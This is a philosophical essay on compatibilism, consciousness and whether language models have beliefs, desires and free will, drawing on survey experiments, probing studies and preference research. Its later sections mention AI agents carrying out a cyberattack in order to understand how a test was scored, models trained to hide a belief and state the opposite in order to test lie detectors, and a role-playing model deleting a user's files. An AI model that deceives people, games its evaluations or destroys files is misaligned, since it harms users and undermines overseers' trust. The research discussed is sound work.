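Compatibilism is the most popular view among philosophers. As List notes, almost 60% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, described themselves as compatibilists. About 19% favored libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that this requires determinism to be false, and about 11% thought there is no free will.

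People's answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer to participants. Before a man called Jeremy is born, it deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the world that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. About 76% of participants judged that Jeremy acted of his own free will, and 83% that he was to blame.

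Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) got a different result in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including people's decisions. When they asked whether anyone in this universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when they told other participants about a man in this universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% judged him fully responsible.

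In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2014), Dylan Murray and Nahmias suspected that many people misread determinism as "bypassing", the idea that events happen regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Participants read about a deterministic universe and rated statements about free will, responsibility, and bypassing (for example, that what people want has no effect on what they end up doing). Most of those who denied free will and responsibility also accepted bypassing, and those who rejected bypassing tended to accept free will. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since a person's wants can be among the causes that determine what she does. Murray and Nahmias therefore concluded that many apparent incompatibilists have misunderstood the question.

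David Rose and Nichols (2013) had already questioned an earlier version of this explanation in *The Lesson of Bypassing*. Their statistical analysis suggested that people first judge determinism incompatible with freedom and then conclude that decisions have no effect, rather than the reverse. In further studies, many participants denied that people in a deterministic universe make decisions at all, although most accepted that people there add numbers.

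These answers bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a person's decision is a choice just as much as a calculator is adding. Many people apparently reject the parallel because they think decisions, unlike sums, require an open future. In *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, Mark Carstensen and colleagues (2025) likewise report that people's incompatibilism does not depend on believing in a non-physical mind. List cites their work as evidence that common sense requires a "fork in the road".

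If this is what people mean by a decision, compatibilists are proposing to change the concept slightly. That would not be unusual, since people kept the word "heat" after they gave up the theory of caloric. The experiments cannot show whether an open future is essential to choosing or just something people have always assumed about it, but they do make it harder for compatibilists to claim that everyone already agrees with them.

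## Whether choosing requires feeling

The person at the breakfast table can smell the tea and may enjoy the first sip. The calculator presumably feels nothing, and many people would say this is why it doesn't choose. Hauser replies that we can't inspect other people's consciousness either, but his reply concerns only how we decide who has a mind. Even if we knew that a system had working beliefs and desires and compared its options by their consequences, but had no experiences, it would not be obvious whether its selections were choices.

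"Consciousness" can mean two things here. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with being in pain or seeing yellow. A state is access conscious, a term Ned Block introduced in 1995, if its information is available for reasoning, deliberation and speech. A robot that could report the temperature of its tea and plan around it would have something like access consciousness, whether or not the tea felt hot to it.

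Some theories that tie action to consciousness seem to require only access consciousness. Schlosser, in *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness*, holds that a conscious intention must start and guide an intentional action, unless the action comes from a habit that the agent formed by acting with conscious intent or later consciously endorsed. So someone who has tea every morning without thinking can still do so intentionally. The National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) argues that control doesn't require consciousness, since nonconscious processes can pursue goals in sophisticated and flexible ways. But people who pursue a goal without noticing it still have feelings, so this evidence can't show what a creature without feelings could do.

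### The zombie at breakfast

The philosopher David Chalmers popularized the idea of a zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as we do but has no conscious experience. A zombie at breakfast would remember what tea and coffee are like, think about the morning ahead, reach for the tea and call it delicious.

John Maier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, distinguishes free will from sentience, the capacity for experience. He thinks a zombie, which lacks sentience, might face several options and freely choose among them. Someone whose every thought and movement came from an outside controller, like a marionette's, could still see yellow but would have no free will. By free will, Maier means what decision theory assumes about agents, which is that they face several options and their choices take effect. This description must be true of the system and not just useful,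 because we could usefully describe a marionette in the same way. Regardless of whether either machine feels anything, he thinks a calculator is not free to answer anything but 8 to 4 + 4, and that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and go, is a much better candidate for free will.

List also thinks that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He argues that we can describe an agent's beliefs, options and control over its actions from the outside, whereas experience is essentially something a subject has from the inside. His example of experience without choice is an "experience machine" that controls nothing.

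The zombie example illustrates this view better than it supports it, because someone who thinks choosing involves feeling will say the zombie only seems to choose, just as it only seems to enjoy its tea. List acknowledges that his conclusion depends on deliberately "thin" definitions of belief and desire, which don't mention experience. He also accepts that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did.

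Dennett thinks the idea of a zombie makes no sense. If he is right, zombies can't be examples of choosing without feeling, but it doesn't follow that choosing requires feeling. A much simpler machine that doesn't duplicate everything a person does might still select by beliefs and desires without feeling anything. To rule this out, an opponent has to show that beliefs or desires depend on experience.

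### Whether anything matters to a zombie

One argument concerns desire. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, propose that consciousness is essential to free will because of its role in caring. In outline, they argue:

1. An agent has free will only if things can matter to it.
2. Things matter to an agent only if it can feel something about how they turn out, such as disappointment when a choice goes badly or satisfaction when it goes well.
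3. These feelings require phenomenal consciousness.
4. An agent without phenomenal consciousness therefore has no free will, however well it reasons.

Nahmias and colleagues draw on the philosopher Chandra Sripada to link caring with feeling. In his account, to care about something is to have a basic motive that many of our other desires serve, that we want to keep, and that brings certain emotions with it. His example is Paul, who cares about children in Sudan and is prone to sadness and despair when things go badly for them. Nahmias and colleagues add guilt, gratitude and similar emotions, which Peter Strawson thought were the basis of holding one another responsible.

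Their conclusion is about free will, and they allow that an unfeeling robot could have motives, evaluate its options and reason in complex ways. To conclude that the robot doesn't choose at all, we would also need the premise that an agent desires something only if it matters to the agent in this felt way. That premise has some appeal, because when people deny that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, they probably mean partly that it doesn't mind the cold.

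The best reply is that we can describe most of what caring does without mentioning feeling. Imagine a zombie version of Paul. He reads about a famine, cancels his holiday to send money, lies awake making plans, and resists every attempt to distract him. He has a lasting motive that organizes his other motives, and he lacks only the felt sadness. If a desire is a state that sets or ranks outcomes for the agent to bring about, he has one. Ordinary people also desire things they will never experience. Someone who leaves money to a hospital in her will wants it to have the money after she is dead. She probably feels something now when she thinks of the hospital, as a defender of the argument could point out, but her desire still seems to be there when she is thinking about something else and feels nothing about it.

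The argument is more persuasive about welfare and punishment. Throwing away the zombie's tea would frustrate his aim but would not make him suffer, and punishing him would not hurt him. We might reasonably doubt that he could deserve to suffer for what he did, but he could still have selected one thing because he preferred it to another.

### Pierre and choice paralysis

Another argument concerns what beliefs and desires are about. In his master's thesis, MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, argues that List's agents might be permanently unable to choose:

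1. List describes agents only from the outside, and no outside facts settle exactly what their beliefs and desires mean.
2. An agent can choose only if the meaning of its beliefs and desires is determinate for it.
3. An agent that fits List's description may therefore be unable to choose.

MacBride bases the first premise on an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life, and nothing else about the utterance shows which is meant. MacBride adds the example "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond". A listener may wonder whether the speaker wants to copy a desk that stood at the pond or to go there and build one. The speaker knows which she means, and MacBride thinks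 this is because of what it is like for her to think the thought. He takes this view from philosophers who hold that experience determines what our thoughts are about.

To support the other premise, MacBride uses the example of a student, whom he calls Pierre, from a 1945 lecture by Jean-Paul Sartre. Pierre has to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England and avenge his brother or stay at home with his grieving mother. When he thinks "I love my mother", he knows what he means because he knows what it has been like to look after her. Without any such experience, according to MacBride, Pierre could not work out which option fits his beliefs and desires.

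List could answer that causal links with the world fix the meaning of an agent's states, as Dretske holds. MacBride objects that a passing rabbit also consists of rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so a causal link with it doesn't settle whether a thought is about the rabbit, its parts or its stages. He admits that his own challenge works only if experience does settle this.

An agent wouldn't necessarily be paralyzed even if outside facts left meaning open. List leaves out how Pierre's thoughts feel to him, but that doesn't mean Pierre has to interpret them as the linguist interprets a stranger's. A zombie Pierre would also do whatever the real Pierre does, so if the real Pierre packs and leaves for England, the zombie does too. MacBride would have to say that the zombie left without choosing to. That view is possible, but calling it "paralysis" is misleading because the zombie still acts.

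Many differences in meaning don't affect what an agent should do. Someone who wants to catch a rabbit and someone who wants to catch a complete set of attached rabbit parts would set the same trap. The two readings of the sentence about the desk call for different actions, but the speaker's other states can settle which is right. If she starts by looking up the measurements of Thoreau's desk and has no plans to travel, she probably wants a copy.

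It is also doubtful that experience could fix meaning. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", rather than "quus", an invented function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Even if a special feeling came with every thought of "plus", a person who had never added numbers of 57 or more could not use it to determine whether to answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. MacBride could reply that the experience of meaning something is unlike any other feeling and includes its own correct interpretation, but that would assume what he needs to explain.

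### What people say about robots

Nahmias and colleagues suspected that their view about caring matches ordinary opinion. They considered an experiment by Joshua Shepherd (2015), in which a humanlike robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that such robots have feelings tended to call Sal free and responsible, and those who read that they have none tended not to. But Shepherd also described the unfeeling robots as not consciously deliberating, and that alone may have led some participants to deny that Sal was free.

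In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues asked 324 students to imagine watching either people or robots that nobody could tell from people without something like an X-ray. One of them, Ryan, stands in a shop holding two kinds of cereal, puts one back and takes the Corn Flakes. Although the behavior was the same, the students credited the robots with much less free will than the people (t = 12.62, or about 1.5 standard deviations given the group sizes). It made no detectable difference whether the robots had learned how to behave or had come with all the information they needed.

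The second study, with 278 students, described only robots. Some students read that the robots really felt pain and emotions, and others read that they only appeared to. The table gives the difference between these groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published F values, assuming equal group sizes.

| What students rated | F | Approximate difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
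| Conscious sensation | 22.03 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | 13.73 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Social emotions, such as guilt | 6.89 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Free will | 3.89 | 0.24 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Understanding of minds | 2.36 | 0.18 | No |
| Moral responsibility | 0.80 | 0.11 | No |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.55 | 0.09 | No |

The effect on free will was small, and there was no clear effect on responsibility, unlike in Shepherd's experiment. One reason may be that many students did not fully accept the description. Even their ratings of whether the robots had sensations differed by only 0.91 points on a seven-point scale.

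Nahmias and colleagues also looked at which ratings accounted for the effect on free will. The difference of 0.31 points practically disappeared once they controlled for the ratings of emotion. Ratings of sensations, such as hearing music, made no separate contribution. This fits their theory that free will depends on caring. But the students rated free will and emotion in the same survey, so those who already thought of the robots as free may have credited them with emotions for that reason. Rose and Nichols raised a similar problem about the order of people's judgements on determinism.

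These ratings also measure more than choice. The free will score combined eight statements, including that the robots can make choices, that they have the ability to do otherwise, and that what they do is up to them. A student could agree that Ryan chose the Corn Flakes and still give a low overall score.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgements, including blame, because they consider instead whether the particular agent is capable of choice. They cite earlier work by Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014). Their explanation leaves open whether people think an agent needs feelings to be capable of choice.

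*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a survey by Heather Gray and colleagues (2007) about the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. People judged agency, which includes planning and acting, separately from experience, which includes sensations and emotions. The 2025 study reports that perceived experience matters more in moral judgements about AI systems than in those about other entities.

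However, blame is an uncertain guide to what people think about choice in machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) discusses more than 80 randomized experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Someone might therefore blame a robot for a bad result without thinking that it chose anything.

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked more directly about freedom. Participants read about John, sitting in his self-driving car with his hands on or off the wheel, and answered yes or no to whether John or the car had acted freely. They also judged whether a humanoid robot, Sophia, and a team of human presenters could feel fear, think and plan. Astobiza reports that people attributed free will more readily to humans than to machines (p < 0.002). But the study had only 25 participants,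 and its results for the roles of thinking and experience in perceiving a mind were not statistically significant (p = 0.104 and 0.164).

Larger and better experiments could show how people use the words "choice" and "free will", and which facts about a robot make them withhold those words, but not whether a zombie chooses. People who say that an unfeeling robot has no choice may think that "choice" implies feeling, or they may doubt that anything without feelings could behave as the story describes. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by asking whether the robot compared the two cereals and took the one it ranked higher. Participants who agreed that it did but still denied that it chose would think that a choice requires something more, and the experimenter could ask them what.

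## Language models as a disputed case

The robots in these experiments were imaginary, but people disagree in much the same way about real machines. A language model produces text through steps that someone with enough time could do on a pocket calculator. It splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers multiplies and adds these numbers, mixing in those of earlier tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. After "She put the kettle on to make some", "tea" might get a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

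Hardly anyone explains what these systems do by citing the arithmetic, though. If a chatbot books the wrong flight, its user may say that it thought the meeting was on Tuesday. Professional investigators also talk this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, attributed a cyberattack by AI agents mainly to the motive of understanding how a test was scored. Such explanations may be literally true, or only convenient, like talk of what a thermostat believes.

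### List's test

List proposes a way to decide. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

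List takes these conditions from ordinary and legal practice. A judge deciding whether someone committed a crime freely may well ask whether they were sleepwalking, but does not ask whether they could have broken the laws of nature or whether they formed their own character. A sleepwalker fails List's test, while a competent adult who signs a contract normally passes it. List wants us to apply the same test to machines by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think a machine meets each condition.

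List thinks we have good reason to ascribe beliefs and goals to many AI systems, because describing only the algorithm would miss much of what they can do. He then argues that a system that meets the first condition also meets the second. If we cite a self-driving car's goals to explain why it drove through a junction rather than stopping, we treat stopping as something the car could have done. To test for causal control, we ask whether the car's actions vary systematically with its goals and its representations of the road, or whether only low-level details explain them. List adds that engineers have a reason to build systems that pass, since people find explanations by goals easier to follow than those by algorithms.

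The inference from agency to having alternatives is rather hasty. The overtrained rat may act on a belief and a desire without considering anything else it could do. List allows an agent's evaluation of its options to be fast and instinctive, so he could say that this rat has options too. But having options would then require much less than it does in McCarthy's theory, where the agent has to compare results.

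Some people object that a programmed system can only do one thing. Maier answers that a language model may give different answers to the same question. This is true, but the variation can come from a random draw among the likely tokens, which is no more evidence of choice than a chess program's random tie-breaker. His better answer is that nobody writes a rule for each thing a trained network does, and that if we call it programmed in some broader sense, human brains may be programmed in that sense too.

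Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them an instruction. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should therefore see them as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, not as acting on their own. List replies that a system can have free will while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His reply answers the objection that these systems act only when prompted, since a waiter who acts only when somebody orders still makes choices. But an instruction to a language model often supplies the goal as well as the occasion for acting, whereas a hibernating animal already has its own goals when it wakes.

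### Martela's agents

List does not claim that any current system meets his criteria, but the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela does. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), a journal article with the same title as Maier's essay, Martela argues that language models have "functional free will" when engineers combine them with memory, planning and execution units. List thinks the word "functional" could mislead people into expecting a fuller, physical kind of free will. He believes no such kind exists, because free will exists only at the level of agents.

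Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes Martela's two examples: Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. He holds that both meet all three conditions for free will, and that we need to assume the latest AI agents have it to understand and predict them.

Researchers built Voyager in 2023 around the language model GPT-4. It works roughly like this:

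1. The model reads a description of the surroundings and of what Voyager is carrying, and proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It writes a short program to carry out the task.
3. Voyager runs the program in the game, and the model uses any error messages to revise it.
4. The model checks whether the task is complete. If so, Voyager stores the program and can use it again in later tasks.

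We can read the program that placed Voyager's furnace, but to explain why the model wrote that program, we would probably have to mention that Voyager needs a furnace to smelt iron. Voyager is a much better case for talking about goals than the thermostat, because it can reach the same result in several ways and tries another when one fails. But its designers supplied the aim behind all these tasks by instructing the model to discover as many different things as possible.

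Spitenik adds less to the argument because it is a fictional drone with whatever abilities its author gives it. It can illustrate what would count as free will, but it can't show that any real drone has it. One Minecraft program is also limited evidence for Martela's claim that his conclusion applies broadly to current language-model agents.

### Autonomy and responsibility

Martela says that free will would bring AI "one step closer" to moral responsibility, and that responsibility may move from the developers to the AI agent. List thinks responsibility also requires moral agency, including the capacity to think about what is right. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack this capacity. AI systems with free will might one day become candidates for responsibility, but meeting the three conditions would not be enough.

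*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List confuses autonomy with the kind of free will that responsibility requires. It distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursue fixed ends flexibly, without human intervention at the time |
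| Strong free will | Also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values |
| Moral responsibility | Also respond to norms and reflect on its own reasons |

According to this article, even the most advanced language models have at most functional autonomy, while strong free will requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. If we call functional autonomy "free will", developers will be able to say that the system made the decision and they did not. The article calls this "algorithmic responsibility evasion".

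The charge of confusion is unfair to List, who says explicitly that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. The article also describes him as a reductionist about causes, even though he defends intentions as difference-making causes. The worry about developers is reasonable, but we can address it without denying that machines choose, just as a dog's owner has to pay when the dog bites someone, even if the dog chose to bite.

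The requirement about ultimate goals is harder to dismiss. Voyager can abandon a task, but it cannot decide that discovery is not worth pursuing. People sometimes give up an ultimate goal, but it is less obvious that they need feelings to do so, or that someone who has never revised an ultimate goal has never made a free choice.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not produce their own goals or maintain themselves by their own activity. Like Farnsworth's demand for a Kantian whole, this argument is more about whether a system's goals are its own than whether it has goals.

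### Looking for beliefs inside the model

List's test depends on whether these systems have beliefs and desires. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine words by probability without reference to meaning. A year later Murray Shanahan, a researcher in artificial intelligence, argued that a bare language model can be said to know things only in the sense that an encyclopedia can, because it only predicts which words follow which.

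Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that such arguments confuse what a system has to produce with how it produces it. Estimating a coin's bias helps someone predict a series of tosses, even if the task is only to predict the tosses. A model might likewise predict text better by keeping track of which statements are true. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. List relies on the revised journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025). In a note to that version, they add that it makes sense to speak of belief if this tracking of truth guides action. An encyclopedia doesn't meet that condition, since its contents don't guide anything it does.

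Researchers look for such states with probes. A probe is a small program trained to classify statements as true or false using the numbers inside a language model as it processes them. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30B, a now very old model. One probe classified 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. Even probes trained on both the original statements and negations about another subject classified only 53% of the negated statements correctly. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in simple positive sentences.

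Another method needs no list of true and false statements. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and tries to minimize

L = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probe's values for the statement and for its negation. The first part is small when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when the probe gives one of them a value near 0. A probe that found the model's beliefs would meet both demands, but so would one that found the word "not". This is mostly what happened. In the model's last layer, the average value was 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy in these tests was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the worst possible score.

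Even a probe that accurately detects whether statements are true might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. Reversing the uncle's advice would produce excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, because he follows his own advice when he buys shares. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore requires that a model use an internal pattern. The pattern must also carry information and be capable of error. Dretske required much the same of the rat's brain state.

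More recent work has improved the probes without removing the difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four worked better on the more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models specially trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. This counts against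 the detectors more than against the beliefs, since his test makes sense only if the trained models do believe something.

### Predicting decisions from one number

We can also look for beliefs by studying a model's behavior, as Dennett would. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicts many of a model's answers.

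1. The model receives a case. It may be a patient who might have kidney disease, a game of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, or a social science experiment whose result the model has to forecast.
2. The researchers put 16 separate questions about it. Three ask how likely something is, for instance that a certain player is the werewolf, and 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. They do this for 500 cases of each kind.
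3. From some of the answers they infer a number z between 0 and 1 for each case.
4. They use z to predict the answers that they held back.

For yes-or-no decisions they assume that

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). A higher degree of belief must therefore always make the same decision more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be empty, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of answers.

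For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to a single direct question about the probability gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models more often pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs.

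A sceptic could answer that a hospital's risk formula would do just as well. Suppose it calculates a patient's chance of kidney disease and recommends a test above a certain threshold. One number then predicts all its recommendations perfectly, yet nobody thinks the formula believes anything. But the formula covers only kidney disease. When Smolin and Wilder fitted their equation to two subjects and applied it to the third, its predictions stayed accurate for the best language models. This shows some of the breadth that Dennett and Davidson look for, though each case was a single decision about a yes-or-no fact.

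The experiment also tested the common objection that a model's answers depend on how someone words the prompt. Suppose that missing a disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test. A doctor who wants to minimize expected harm should then order the test whenever the chance of disease is above one third. The same threshold applies to a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), where r is the ratio of the first amount to the second. Weaker models treated these equivalent problems differently, and often bet only at a higher probability. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, such effects had largely disappeared. The objection therefore held against earlier models but is now much weaker for beliefs of this kind.

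### Whether language models want anything

These decisions required a desire as well as a belief, but the researchers supplied the desire. When they changed the costs in the prompt, the strongest model changed its decisions roughly as instructed. This looks like the rat that presses its lever less when its food is spoiled, but the rat itself had come to find the food unpleasant, while the model had only read a sentence about costs.

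Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, and fitted the choices to the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the difference into a probability. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

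A model's stated preferences may form a coherent ranking but have little to do with how it acts, and the ranking may depend on the questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values models seemed to express changed with the way the questions were presented. A model's answers about some values also did not reliably predict its answers about others.

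In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) asked models which subjects they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and select subjects there, sometimes with rewards or costs attached. The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their selections, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate questionnaire about well-being, the models' answers changed when the researchers altered the prompt in ways that should not have mattered. The correlation between stated preferences and selections is better evidence of desire than a questionnaire alone, because it links what the models say to what they do, but it is weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

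Having a goal should also affect how hard a system works for it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured whether models use their abilities when pursuing a goal. They tested models on small parts of a task with building blocks, such as finding a block's height, and used the results to calculate how well each model should do on the whole task. A model that measures carefully when that is its only task, but carelessly when a larger goal depends on it, gets a low score for goal-directedness. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. So these models had a somewhat stable tendency to pursue a goal they were given, but they didn't use their full abilities to do it.

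Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied failures in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make much the same mistake each time, while a system with no steady goal should make different ones. They measured

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

which is the share of a model's error that changes from one attempt to the next. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Greater size did not reliably help, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This makes it risky to infer a hidden desire from a single bad result. It does not show that models want nothing, since a tired person who badly wants to get home may also take a different wrong turning each night.

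### Whose beliefs and desires they are

Another objection is that a language model only plays a character. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) defends a view of this kind with the example of a guessing game. A person who agrees to think of an object for others to guess will normally settle on one. A model might say that it has thought of an object, but if someone regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. In that case, it did not have one object in mind all along.

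Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could choose an object while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found signs that such reasoning matters. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning they followed. Answers from one line usually helped to predict decisions in another, but answers from the same line predicted them better. Some beliefs therefore seem to belong to the model in general, and others only to one conversation. List holds that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, but this leaves open whether each conversation is a separate agent.

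The character itself can also change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models playing many characters and found a direction in it that corresponds to how far a model is acting as its usual helpful assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant made models more likely to take on another identity. Some conversations had a similar effect on their own, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or those that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

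An actor who plays Macbeth does not want the king dead, and his other desires keep him from bringing a real dagger. If a language model playing a character has access to someone's files and deletes them, the files are gone no matter who wanted them deleted. The character's aims then function partly as desires do, because they help explain the deletion and a different character might have left the files alone. But the model has nothing like the actor's own life outside the role. The closest equivalent researchers have found is the assistant, but it is also a character produced by training, and a long conversation can weaken it.
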